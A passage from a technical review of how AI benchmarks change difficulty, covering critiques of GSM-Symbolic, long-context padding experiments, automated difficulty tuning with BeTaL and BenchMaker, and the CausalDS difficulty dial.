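| Added clauses | The reasoning | The difficulty of each arithmetic operation |
| Irrelevant clause | Picking out the relevant facts | The calculation and its answer |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. These are the accuracies (%) of five of them.

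| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

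Changing only the names in the original questions shifted scores much less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

### Were the new numbers harder?

The best-known critique came a month later from Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*. They noticed that one published template could never reproduce its original question. The original had 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls, but the template drew the total from the range 100 to 500 and the number of balls from the range 85 to 200.

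To find out how much this matters, they gave two models plain addition problems and estimated how accuracy depends on the number of digits. They used this to calculate the chance that each model would get all three operations in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the new versions. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. Because this calculation covers a single template, it shows only that larger numbers could explain some of the drops.

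Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they had to widen the ranges slightly to get enough valid versions, and that three-digit answers became more common. They argue that the models could still handle the arithmetic. As evidence, they report that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions were correct on GSM8K, and 98.3% on the new versions.

Even that small difference can matter, because errors compound. On questions with four operations, these rates would give scores of 95.7% and 93.4%, which accounts for about two of the eight points the model lost. Arithmetic is a much less plausible explanation for the results with two added clauses. The model got 97.1% of the equations right on those questions, which would give a score of 79% even with eight operations, but it scored 41.8%.

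### Did the drops exceed chance?

To test whether the drops were real, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 scores on the new versions with its score on the original questions. They found a significant difference for most models. But their test treated the original score as exact, even though it came from only 100 questions.

Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in both scores, and found a significant difference between them for only four of the 25 models. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the new versions, and Llama3-8b did better.

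Two of these four results probably come from errors in the published scores. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the original questions, yet *GSM-Symbolic* lists both at 25.6% on the new ones, with the same standard deviation. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version scored 61% and 74% on the original questions, but they also share an average on the new ones, 74.6%. Someone probably copied the figures from one row to another.

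Fisher's test can also miss real drops. A model that scored 87% on the originals had to lose about eight points to reach significance, and Gemma 2 9B, which lost 7.9, just missed. Most of the 21 non-significant results are therefore better described as inconclusive than as evidence that nothing changed.

Pairing the questions by template gives a more sensitive comparison, in which the original questions count as one more way of filling in the blanks. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% on the 50 new exams, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and its original score was 2.6 standard deviations above that average. That would be unusual for a random set of names and numbers. Phi-3.5-mini's original score was 1.7 standard deviations above its average, which is much less surprising.

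*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, the later version of Ivanova and colleagues' critique, published in ICLR Blogposts, also tests several models together. It uses seven models, one from each family, to avoid counting near-duplicates. The drop from the original problems to the new versions had a two-sided p-value of 0.047 with the largest model in each family and 0.078 with the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline. The irrelevant clause, by contrast, significantly lowered every model's score.

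Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a question should get every renamed version right, rather than getting each one right with some probability. Gemma 2 9B did not meet this standard, because it sometimes got a renamed version wrong after answering the original correctly.

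This is a good argument that the model is inconsistent, and larger numbers can't explain the inconsistency, because only the names changed. But it doesn't show that the model scored higher on the original questions on average, as one would expect if it had memorised them.

### Splitting difficulty into features

To separate the effects of reasoning and arithmetic, an evaluator can use the *linear logistic test model*, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973. It takes the simplest item response model, σ(θ − β), and writes the difficulty β of each question as a weighted sum of its features:

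β = c + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Here q₁ and q₂ are the feature values (such as the number of clauses), w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and c is a constant. A radical has a weight clearly different from zero. An incidental has a weight close to zero, which the evaluator should confirm with an equivalence test.

In this invented example, a model answers questions with or without an added clause, and the questions contain two-digit or three-digit numbers. The log-odds of a correct answer are in brackets.

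| | Two-digit numbers | Three-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No added clause | 90.0% (2.2) | 85.8% (1.8) |
| One added clause | 80.2% (1.4) | 73.1% (1.0) |

Adding a clause lowers the log-odds by 0.8 in both columns, and adding a digit lowers them by 0.4 in both rows, so these are the two weights. If a benchmark contained only the easiest and hardest of these four groups, the evaluator would see a fall from 90.0% to 73.1% and might attribute all of it to reasoning, although a third of the change in log-odds comes from the larger numbers. No statistical method could separate the two effects using those groups alone, because any two weights that add up to 1.2 would fit equally well. The evaluator needs at least one of the other groups, such as questions with an added clause but numbers of the original size.

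The fourth group is a check on the model. If accuracy there were 65% instead of 73.1%, the two features would interact, and simply adding their effects would be wrong. An interaction is quite likely, because an added clause usually brings extra operations, and larger numbers make each operation harder.

Clauses also differ in how many operations they add. One of Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call whose price per minute drops after 10 minutes, which takes four operations to work out. Adding a second price drop after 25 minutes raises the number of operations to seven. Then adding a 25% discount on large bills requires only one more multiplication and a comparison. Counting operations would probably predict difficulty better than counting clauses.

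Fischer's model assumes that each feature has the same weight for every test-taker, which may not hold for language models. In Ivanova and colleagues' addition test, each extra digit lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.42 for Llama 3 8B and by 0.26 for Phi-3.5-mini. Phi still lost more accuracy, because Llama started so close to 100%. When the numbers go from two digits to three with no carrying, Phi's estimated accuracy falls from 94.9% to 91.7%, and Llama's from 99.7% to 99.2%.

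Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a similar method on real data. They reran 20 of the original 25 models, all with open weights, and fitted this equation to each:

log-odds of a correct answer = template + b₁ × new version + b₂ × size of numbers.

The first term gives each template its own baseline difficulty so that, unlike in Fischer's model, the features don't have to explain everything. The last term adds up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, which roughly counts their digits.

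Without the term for number size, eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect of the new versions. Chance alone would produce about one. Gemma-7b was not among the eight, which supports the suspicion that its published score was wrong.

The numbers in the new versions were larger. Długosz and colleagues measured a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12, which means that at the cut-off where the original and new questions differed most, the share of numbers below it differed by 12 percentage points. Once they adjusted for number size, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

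Losing significance doesn't prove that the numbers caused the drop, because adding a related variable also makes the estimates less precise. There is further evidence for Phi-2, whose drop disappeared when it wrote a Python program and left the arithmetic to the computer, but remained when it worked in ordinary language with reworded example solutions. Larger numbers had little or no effect on Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for maths, and their drops were significant only with the original prompt. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these two models' drops except patterns learned from training data.

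### Searching for the hardest version

Mirzadeh and colleagues filled in their templates at random. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) instead search for the versions that are hardest for a given model. LPDS stands for "logic-preserving difficulty scaling", and the logic is preserved because the template keeps the solution steps the same.

They first collect up to 200 correct responses from the model to other versions of the same template. They then give each new version a difficulty score, which measures how far the model's internal activations during its response are from those during the correct responses. The search works as follows:

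1. Start from one version and change one blank at a time, such as a name or a number. Add some random versions for variety.
2. Use a cheap score based only on the question to choose 16 candidates for each current version, including some at random.
3. Run the model on the candidates and calculate their difficulty scores.
4. Keep the 16 versions with the highest scores and repeat, for 15 rounds in total.

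For Llama 3.1 8B, the median accuracy on the 16 versions kept was zero after six rounds. Mondorf and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy on all the versions explored with its accuracy on the original GSM8K questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell by 17.6% under the search, compared with 9.7% when they sampled the same number of versions at random. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust of the seven models, with a drop of 2.3% under the search.

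The search clearly finds questions these models get wrong, but it may not isolate *robustness*, the ability to solve a problem whatever its surface details. Mondorf and colleagues kept the number ranges from *GSM-Symbolic*, but the search can still pick the hardest numbers within them, such as those that require more carrying. In the examples they examined, responses with medium difficulty scores typically contained small arithmetic errors. Their main experiments let names and numbers vary together, so the results cannot separate the effect of harder arithmetic from sensitivity to irrelevant details.

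An evaluator could separate the effects of names and numbers by running the search for hard versions once with the numbers fixed and once with the names fixed. The evaluator could also give the hard versions to other models. Versions that are hard for every model probably contain harder arithmetic, while those that only one model gets wrong are better evidence that the model is brittle.

The difficulty score also fails the held-out requirement that Lu and colleagues set for their game players, because it comes from the same response that is graded for correctness. Wrong solutions usually differ from correct ones, so a fall in accuracy as the score rises is partly built in. For Llama 3.1 8B on these templates, a wrong response had a higher score than a correct one 80% of the time. For the score that uses only the question, the figure was 54%, barely better than guessing.

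### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

Adding an irrelevant clause caused the largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic*, and statistical noise can't explain them. The clause should leave the correct answer unchanged, but a reader may reasonably think it changes the answer. For example, someone who mentions that five kiwis were small might want to leave them out of the count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so a language model wrote new ones for the rerun, and these caused almost the same drop as the originals. A second language model checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a player's baskets had later been confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. On the 117 of 945 questions that passed, the drop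 shrank to between 0 and 2 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Ambiguity therefore probably explains much of the original effect. However, 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points, and a language-model judge may reject exactly the clauses that confuse language models. A second judge kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were again indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would be a more independent check.

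The large drops from new numbers and added clauses mostly occurred in small models from 2024 and earlier. Even then, GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points on the new names and numbers, and o1-preview scored 94.0% with two added clauses. When models score this close to the maximum on grade-school problems, an unchanged score is little evidence of whether the numbers are incidental. An evaluator would need templates for problems that current models still sometimes get wrong.

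## Lengthening the input while the task stays the same

*GSM-Symbolic* added one irrelevant sentence to a maths problem. Other evaluations add tens of thousands of words and leave the problem unchanged. Input length is a popular knob because it is easy to adjust and because developers advertise models that accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. The best-known test of this kind, needle-in-a-haystack, hides one fact (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about that fact.

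Lengthening the input is supposed to make the relevant text harder to find, so it should lower retrieval scores and leave reasoning scores unchanged, like the distractor knob in the earlier worked example. The length knob leaks if it also makes a model worse at using facts it has already found.

### The same two facts in more text

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that depend on two facts. For example, one paragraph says that Julie is younger than Julian, another says that Samantha is younger than Julie, and the question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. They kept these paragraphs fixed and added padding until the input grew from about 250 tokens to 3,000. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would score 50%.

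One kind of padding consisted of more copies of the two key paragraphs, so the model didn't have to search for the relevant facts. Accuracy still fell with length, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant text. Book extracts mostly lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from other questions of the same type did, which is odd if the difficulty lies in telling relevant text from similar but irrelevant text.

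Longer inputs also affected other skills. Models more often declined to answer or leaned towards answering "false". When told to reason step by step, they more often gave the answer first or left out one of the key facts. Accuracy alone does not distinguish between these failures.

### Reciting the evidence and still failing

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured retrieval and accuracy on the same problems. Each input began with the evidence, then had up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays, and ended with the question. The tasks were GSM8K, MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and adding up three variables from a list of 50. To check retrieval, the researchers asked the model in a separate run to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any difference as a failure.

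This table gives the changes in percentage points between no padding and 30,000 tokens of it.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, recitation | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, recitation | Mistral 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | −17.0 | −85.0 | −1.0 | −66.0 |
| GSM8K | −10.1 | −12.3 | −10.7 | −34.2 |
| MMLU | 0.0 | −24.2 | −28.9 | −20.3 |
| HumanEval | −10.8 | −47.6 | +9.5 | −34.8 |

With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama still recited 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly. Failed recitations could therefore explain at most 3 of the 24 points it lost. An evaluator who assumed that length affects only retrieval would wrongly attribute the whole loss to retrieval.

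"Perfect retrieval" overstates some of the other results. For Llama on GSM8K and Mistral on MMLU, failures to recite could account for most or all of the lost accuracy. In the other six comparisons, accuracy fell by at least 23 points more than recitation did.

Reciting may also be easier than the retrieval a task requires. A model can copy a list of 50 variables in order without having to find the three needed for the question, so some of the large losses on variable sums could still be retrieval failures.

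A second experiment avoids this problem. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence for GSM8K problems, then gave it a new prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of padding, this raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The same method scored 76.2% without padding, so padding now lowered accuracy by 9.5 points instead of 35. Roughly a quarter of the original loss therefore came from faulty recitation, and the rest from solving the problem with the long text still in the input.

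### Padding with nothing in it

Because essays might distract a model, Du and colleagues also tried blank spaces. They then masked the padding, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The padding still counted in the position numbering, which put the evidence and the question at positions 30,000 tokens apart. On MMLU, Llama's score fell 20.2 points with spaces and 21.1 with masking, nearly as much as with essays. It fell 19.4 points even when the spaces came before the evidence, which left the evidence right next to the question.

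*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) questions whether masked padding is a fair test of length. Liu reproduced the masking effect on MMLU with two other models, then applied masking to a simple retrieval task, finding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." With 32,000 tokens of unmasked filler (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to about 50%. Masking probably lowers the model's accuracy because it leaves a gap in the position numbers, and its training didn't include such gaps.

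Blank spaces also do more than lengthen the input. On MMLU with about 4,000 tokens of padding, the same model scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with spaces, compared with 59.1% without padding. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU at greater lengths, so it is unclear how much of the loss at 30,000 tokens comes from using masked text or spaces. Those kinds of padding can't explain the losses with ordinary essays, which were the largest in six of Du and colleagues' eight comparisons.

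Liu concludes that competing statements cause most retrieval failures. When statements about other secret codes filled the input, Qwen's accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. But most of that drop came from statements that gave a different code for the river, which is what the question asks about. Nothing marks one of the river's codes as correct, so the question no longer has a single answer, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to find the original statement. When the competing statements were only about the codes of other things, the question was still answerable and the five models tested scored 97% to 100%. Liu could measure this only up to about 2,000 tokens, because every longer input contained a conflicting code.

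### Word overlap between question and evidence

The river question repeats the wording of the statement that answers it, which gives the model an easy clue. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed that clue. In one example, the needle is a statement that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In a harder version, the question is about the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony. In the original needle test, about 90% of the question's words also appear in the needle, compared with 7% in *NoLiMa*.

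At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models scored less than half what they scored on short texts. These are Llama 3.3 70B's accuracies (%).

| Question | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the needle's own words | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| One step of association | 84.1 | 56.2 |
| One step, with four names to choose from | 98.7 | 93.1 |
| Two steps of association | 57.4 | 25.9 |
| Two steps, with four names to choose from | 96.3 | 87.2 |

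Offering four names as answer choices puts one word from the needle back into the question. If the model only guessed among the four names when it didn't know the answer, its one-step score at 32,000 tokens would rise to only about 67%, so the names must also help it find the needle.

A simplified calculation shows why length and overlap might interact. The attention mechanism gives every token in the input a score, and the evidence receives the share

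a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^sⱼ),

where s is the score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of the other tokens. Suppose that a needle sharing words with the question scores 10 points above every padding token. Its share of attention is 96% with 1,000 padding tokens and 42% with 30,000. If the needle shares no words with the question and scores only 7 points above the padding, its share falls from 52% to 4%. Liu found that one small model coped well until the measured share fell to about 35%. In this example, the first needle would stay above that threshold and the second would not.

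Real models have many attention heads, and Liu did not intervene on attention to test whether it causes the failures. But an evaluator who lengthens the input without controlling word overlap could find almost no effect or a very large one, depending on the questions' wording. Look-alike passages can also affect the results. In *NoLiMa* tests where the right passage was always present, *UNREAL* (2026) reports more interference from passages selected by a search than from the same number of random ones.

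Modarressi and colleagues observe that the accuracy gap between one-step and two-step questions widens as texts get longer. For Llama 3.3 70B, it grows from 20 points at 4,000 tokens to 30 at 32,000. In log-odds, however, the gap stays between 1.30 and 1.37 at all four lengths tested, so on that scale the extra step adds about the same difficulty regardless of length.

They also tested length separately from distance by keeping the needle within the last 2,000 tokens and adding text only before those tokens. Accuracy on two-step questions still fell as the input grew, in line with the loss Du and colleagues found when the evidence was next to the question.

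### Reasoning steps and length as separate knobs

*GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates arithmetic problems with separate knobs for the number of operations and the input length. It starts from a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the number of lions in a zoo, and the links show which quantities determine which others. To lengthen the problem, it adds irrelevant quantities that depend on the original ones. The original quantities don't depend on the added ones, so the answer doesn't change.

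They summarise each model's performance by the area under its curve of accuracy against number of operations. Perfect accuracy over ten operation counts is worth 1,000. The response matrix for Qwen2.5-72B looks like this:

| Knob | Problems solved | Relevant facts found | Reasoning, given the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of operations, without padding | Below 50% at 21 operations and below 10% at 40 (hardest problem set) | Not measured | Not measured |
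| Input length, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | Area falls from 927 to 564 (average of three sets) | Not measured | Not measured |

Both knobs make the problems harder, but filling the four empty cells would show whether either one moves only its intended metric. A wrong answer on a long problem could mean the model used an irrelevant quantity or miscalculated with the right ones. To fill the cells, an evaluator could ask the model to list the quantities it needs and, in a separate run, give it the problem with those quantities already marked.

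The length knob also adds decoys, because Zhou and colleagues wrote the padding to resemble the real problem. A search program that could filter out random sentences couldn't filter out this padding. They acknowledge that problems with more operations need more text. At a fixed length of 8,000 tokens, adding operations therefore leaves less room for padding and reduces the number of decoys.

In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) used 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens to estimate the effects of length and reasoning depth. They define depth as the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models.

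Within a task, increasing length from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the expected score by 1.7 points, and the same increase in depth lowered it by 1.6. The extra length lowered scores by 1.2 points on shallow questions and 1.8 on deep ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.43 to +0.10 points, so it is unclear whether length and depth interact. Length lowered scores significantly more when the evidence was spread widely through the document.

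These figures don't show what padding would do. The regression holds the share of evidence in the text constant, so it compares a short document with a longer one that has more evidence in the same proportion. Padding lowers that share because it adds text without adding evidence. Qin and colleagues recommend a causal test that varies the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed.

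### Newer models

Some of the stronger models in Du and colleagues' study lost much less accuracy than Llama and Mistral. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K and lost 4 on MMLU. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, but guessing among the four options would score 25%, so it must often have given no valid answer. Its drop is therefore weak evidence about its reasoning. Du and colleagues did not check recitation for these models because the models sometimes refused to recite.

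Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on the strongest models of late 2026. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) comes closest. It put a long extract from Shakespeare before problems from a set of 400 olympiad maths questions and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The problem always came last and in one piece, so the model hardly had to search for it.

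| Model | Olympiad maths (points) | Reasoning tokens on olympiad maths | GPQA-Diamond (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | −9.8 | −51% | −20.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.7 | −43% | −3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −5.7 | −32% | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −4.0 | −21% | −3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −2.5 | −14% | 0.0 |

Most of these losses are far smaller than the ones Du and colleagues found in Llama and Mistral, so padding probably lowers accuracy less in better models. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the padding differ. The standard error of each olympiad difference is about 3 points if we treat the two runs as unpaired, so only the first two losses clearly exceed chance. However, all five models lost accuracy, and the ones that shortened their reasoning most lost the most.

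Rodionov and colleagues traced much of the shortening to less self-checking. In one test, they removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and let it write 64 new ones. Although the reasoning up to that point was identical, the model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases without padding and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding. Input length therefore affected how much the model checked its work, which a retrieval score does not measure.

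Not every test finds that longer input changes task performance. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many separate items to process at once and added irrelevant text to each item. The added text barely changed average performance.

Texts without word overlap are still hard for at least some newer small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on *NoLiMa* as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but only from 85.2% to 75.4% on a question-answering task.

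### Is length a demand of its own?

All of this counts as leakage only if length is supposed to test retrieval. One could argue that working with a long input is an ability in itself, and that no separate retrieval metric could isolate it. A language model consults the input again for every token it writes, rather than finding the evidence once and then reasoning about it, so a long text might weaken each lookup even when the model can recite the passage on request. Du and colleagues question the usual division of long-input tasks into retrieval and problem solving.

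This is a reasonable position for a benchmark presented only as a measure of how well models work with long inputs. Its designers could not then attribute a low score to retrieval. They would also have to say which kind of length they mean. On MMLU, adding 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by less than 2 points, while adding the same number of blank spaces lowered it by 23. To support a claim about length in general, they should show that scores drop with several kinds of ordinary text, whether or not the questions share words with the evidence.

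The argument's rejection of retrieval metrics is also too strong. Giving Mistral its own recitation in a short prompt removed most of the loss, so an evaluator can at least partly separate finding the evidence in a long input from using it there. A better metric would record both in the same run, since a model may read differently when its only job is to copy. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts *NoLiMa* to do this by requiring models to cite the needle along with their answer, in texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. If the share of correct citations stays flat as the text grows while answers get worse, the evaluator has good evidence that length is impairing more than retrieval.

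## Difficulty tuned automatically to reach a target score

In most of the cases so far, a person picked a setting, such as input length, and increased it. A program can instead adjust many settings at once until a model's score reaches a chosen level. This is attractive because models improve quickly, so fixed benchmarks soon become too easy. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, BeTaL ("Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop", where LLM means large language model). Its benchmarks come fairly close to the requested scores, but it tunes only the overall score.

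### How BeTaL searches

BeTaL needs a task template with adjustable settings and a program that generates problems and their answers from it. One language model (the designer) chooses the settings, and another (the target model) takes the test.

1. The designer reads a description of the task, the permitted values of each setting and the target score, and proposes a value for every setting.
2. The program checks that the values are permitted and generates a small set of problems.
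3. The target model attempts the problems, and the program records the gap between its score and the target.
4. The program adds the settings and the score to the designer's next prompt, and the loop repeats.

After ten rounds, BeTaL returns the settings with the smallest gap.

Dsouza and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the arithmetic task, the model must find a sequence of operations that turns one number into another. In the spatial task, the model must work out where particles end up after moving and rotating on a square board, which can itself move and rotate. The third task adapts τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves airline customers. The target model was o4-mini, and the target scores were 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. This table shows the average miss, in percentage points, on fresh problems generated from the chosen settings.

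| Designer | Arithmetic | Spatial | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Random search, no language model | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |

The headline range, 5.3 to 13.2 points, comes from the GPT-5 row. BeTaL beat random search in every column, but the uncertainty is large. For example, the 95% interval around GPT-5's 5.3 points extends 12.8 points either way.

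Some of the miss is sampling noise. The final airline test had only 50 tasks, so even perfectly chosen settings would miss by about 5 points on average. The trial runs were smaller, with 30 airline tasks or 10 arithmetic problems. A score on 10 problems is always a multiple of 10%, so it can't come closer than 5 points to a target of 25%. Keeping the best of ten noisy trials also favours settings that landed near the target by luck. With GPT-5 as designer, the average miss on the airline task was 5.3 points during the search and 13.2 on fresh tasks.

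### Many settings can give the same score

Dsouza and colleagues plot the settings the designers chose for the spatial task. To reach a target score of 25%, the designers used large boards, many actions and many kinds of action. To reach 50%, they reduced all three and almost eliminated board movements, but kept a fair number of particle movements. Moving the board is an effective way to make the task harder because it also moves every particle.

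The 25% benchmark therefore tests whether a model can follow a moving board, but the 50% benchmark hardly does. If a model scores lower on the 25% benchmark, the cause could be the moving board, the longer sequence of actions or the larger grid. A single score isn't enough to tell which. The same is true of *AgentCE-Bench*, but its settings are independent, whereas here the tuner changes them together.

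Two sets of problems can meet the same target score but differ in whether they detect a newer model's progress. Suppose the target is 50%, and a model gets each particle move right 93.3% of the time and each board rotation right 84% of the time, with independent errors. It scores 50% both on problems with ten particle moves and on problems with four board rotations, so BeTaL could return either set. If a newer model gets 92% of rotations right but is no better at particle moves, it scores 72% on the rotation problems and still 50% on the particle problems.

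Settings can also cancel each other's effects. In the arithmetic task, an operation that needs two inputs uses the current number for both, so a subtraction always gives 0. A sequence of any length that ends in a subtraction therefore has the same result as a single subtraction. Dsouza and colleagues note that the task has several such degenerate solutions. The task's largest misses came at the 25% target.

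Dsouza and colleagues argue that BeTaL's benchmarks test fundamental abilities, because two other models gave consistent results on the airline and arithmetic tasks. Those results are reasonable evidence that the hard versions are hard for more than one model. But they don't identify which ability makes the hard versions difficult, because longer sequences and degenerate solutions would affect other models too.

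### Asking a model for harder questions

BeTaL measures the difficulty of what it produces. A simpler approach is to skip that measurement and ask a language model to write questions at a stated difficulty. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking GPT-4o mini for multiple-choice questions at levels from 1 to 10. It measured each question's actual difficulty as the average error rate of a set of models.

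The rank correlation between intended and actual difficulty was only 0.021 for questions on the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It was 0.109 for maths questions and 0.047 for commonsense ones. Like the random decoys in *Mem2ActBench*, this knob barely moves its target metric, so it fails whether or not it also moves other metrics.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for a better measure of difficulty. Asking the model to rate its finished questions raised the correlation to just 0.089. They had more success when they made the model sit its own test, answering each question T times, and defined difficulty as

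β = (answers that disagree with the answer key) / T.

This correlated with actual difficulty at 0.415, and at 0.477 in the complete system, BenchMaker. The difficulty levels that people assigned to MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated with the models' error rates at only 0.143.

The new measure is useful for sorting questions, but it doesn't explain why a question is hard. The cause could be obscure knowledge, a long calculation or a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, the generator's answers don't match it and the scoring program marks other models' correct answers as errors, which raises both intended and actual difficulty. On the maths questions, adding two error-checking steps lowered the error rate on the hardest subset from 62.8% to 51.5%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that wrong keys had made the models look worse than they were. Even in the complete system, a manual check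 of 80 questions found three with wrong keys and three with no correct option.

### Three shifts on one dial

The dial in *CausalDS*, the test of causal reasoning described at the start, doesn't rewrite questions. It changes how often each kind appears in the exam. For a dial setting d between 0 and 1, the generator multiplies the original weights by these factors and rescales them to add up to 1:

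question type: e^(β(2d − 1)(r − 2))

output form: e^(δ(2d − 1)(f − c))

data quality: e^(γ(2d − 1)(q − 1))

Here r is the question's rung on Pearl's ranking, from 1 to 3, f is the difficulty rank of the answer format, and c is the middle rank. The value of q is 0 for clean data, 1 for noisy measurements and 2 for noisier ones. The constants β, δ and γ set the strength of each shift and are normally 1.

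At d = 0.5, every factor is 1, so the weights don't change. If the three rungs start with equal weights, increasing d from 0 to 1 raises the share of rung-3 questions from 9% to 67%. If the data-quality levels also start with equal weights, the share of tasks with the noisiest data rises by the same amount at the same time.

To test data quality alone, an evaluator would set β and δ to 0, leave γ at 1 and sweep d. Noisy measurements should make numerical estimates worse, but they never change the causal structure, so they shouldn't affect the judgement of whether the data can answer the question. Two similar sweeps would test the question type and the output form.

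Neither published exam adjusts the difficulty setting. The realistic exam uses d = 0.5, and the hard exam sets all three constants to 0 and specifies its own mix of tasks. *CausalDS* does check whether 12 models did worse on the tasks it ranks as harder.

The ranking of data quality held, at least for the noisiest data. The ranking of output forms held on average, but in only five of nine question families on the realistic exam and three of four on the hard one. The ranking of question types did not hold. On the realistic exam, where lower scores are better, rung 1 scored 0.486, rung 2 0.376 and rung 3 0.136, so the questions ranked hardest were the easiest. Many rung-3 tasks were yes-or-no questions with high pass rates, while rung 1 included the prediction tasks with the largest errors.

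Parts of the dial could therefore work against each other. A higher loss means worse answers. In a rough calculation using equal starting weights and the realistic exam's adjusted differences in average loss, turning d from 0 to 1 would lower the loss by about 0.15 through the change in rungs and raise it by about 0.11 through the change in data quality. The output forms would probably still make the exam harder overall, but an evaluator who saw only the total would not know that the change in rungs was making it easier.

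Of the three knobs, data quality looks the most promising for moving only its intended metric. These results compare the mildest and most severe levels of measurement noise on the hard exam.

| Model | Median error in numerical answers | Pass rate on other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.060 to 0.331 | 100.0 to 82.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.025 to 0.297 | 62.6 to 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.042 to 0.282 | 80.1 to 85.2 |
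| GPT-5.5 | 0.117 to 1.606 | 80.0 to 62.0 |

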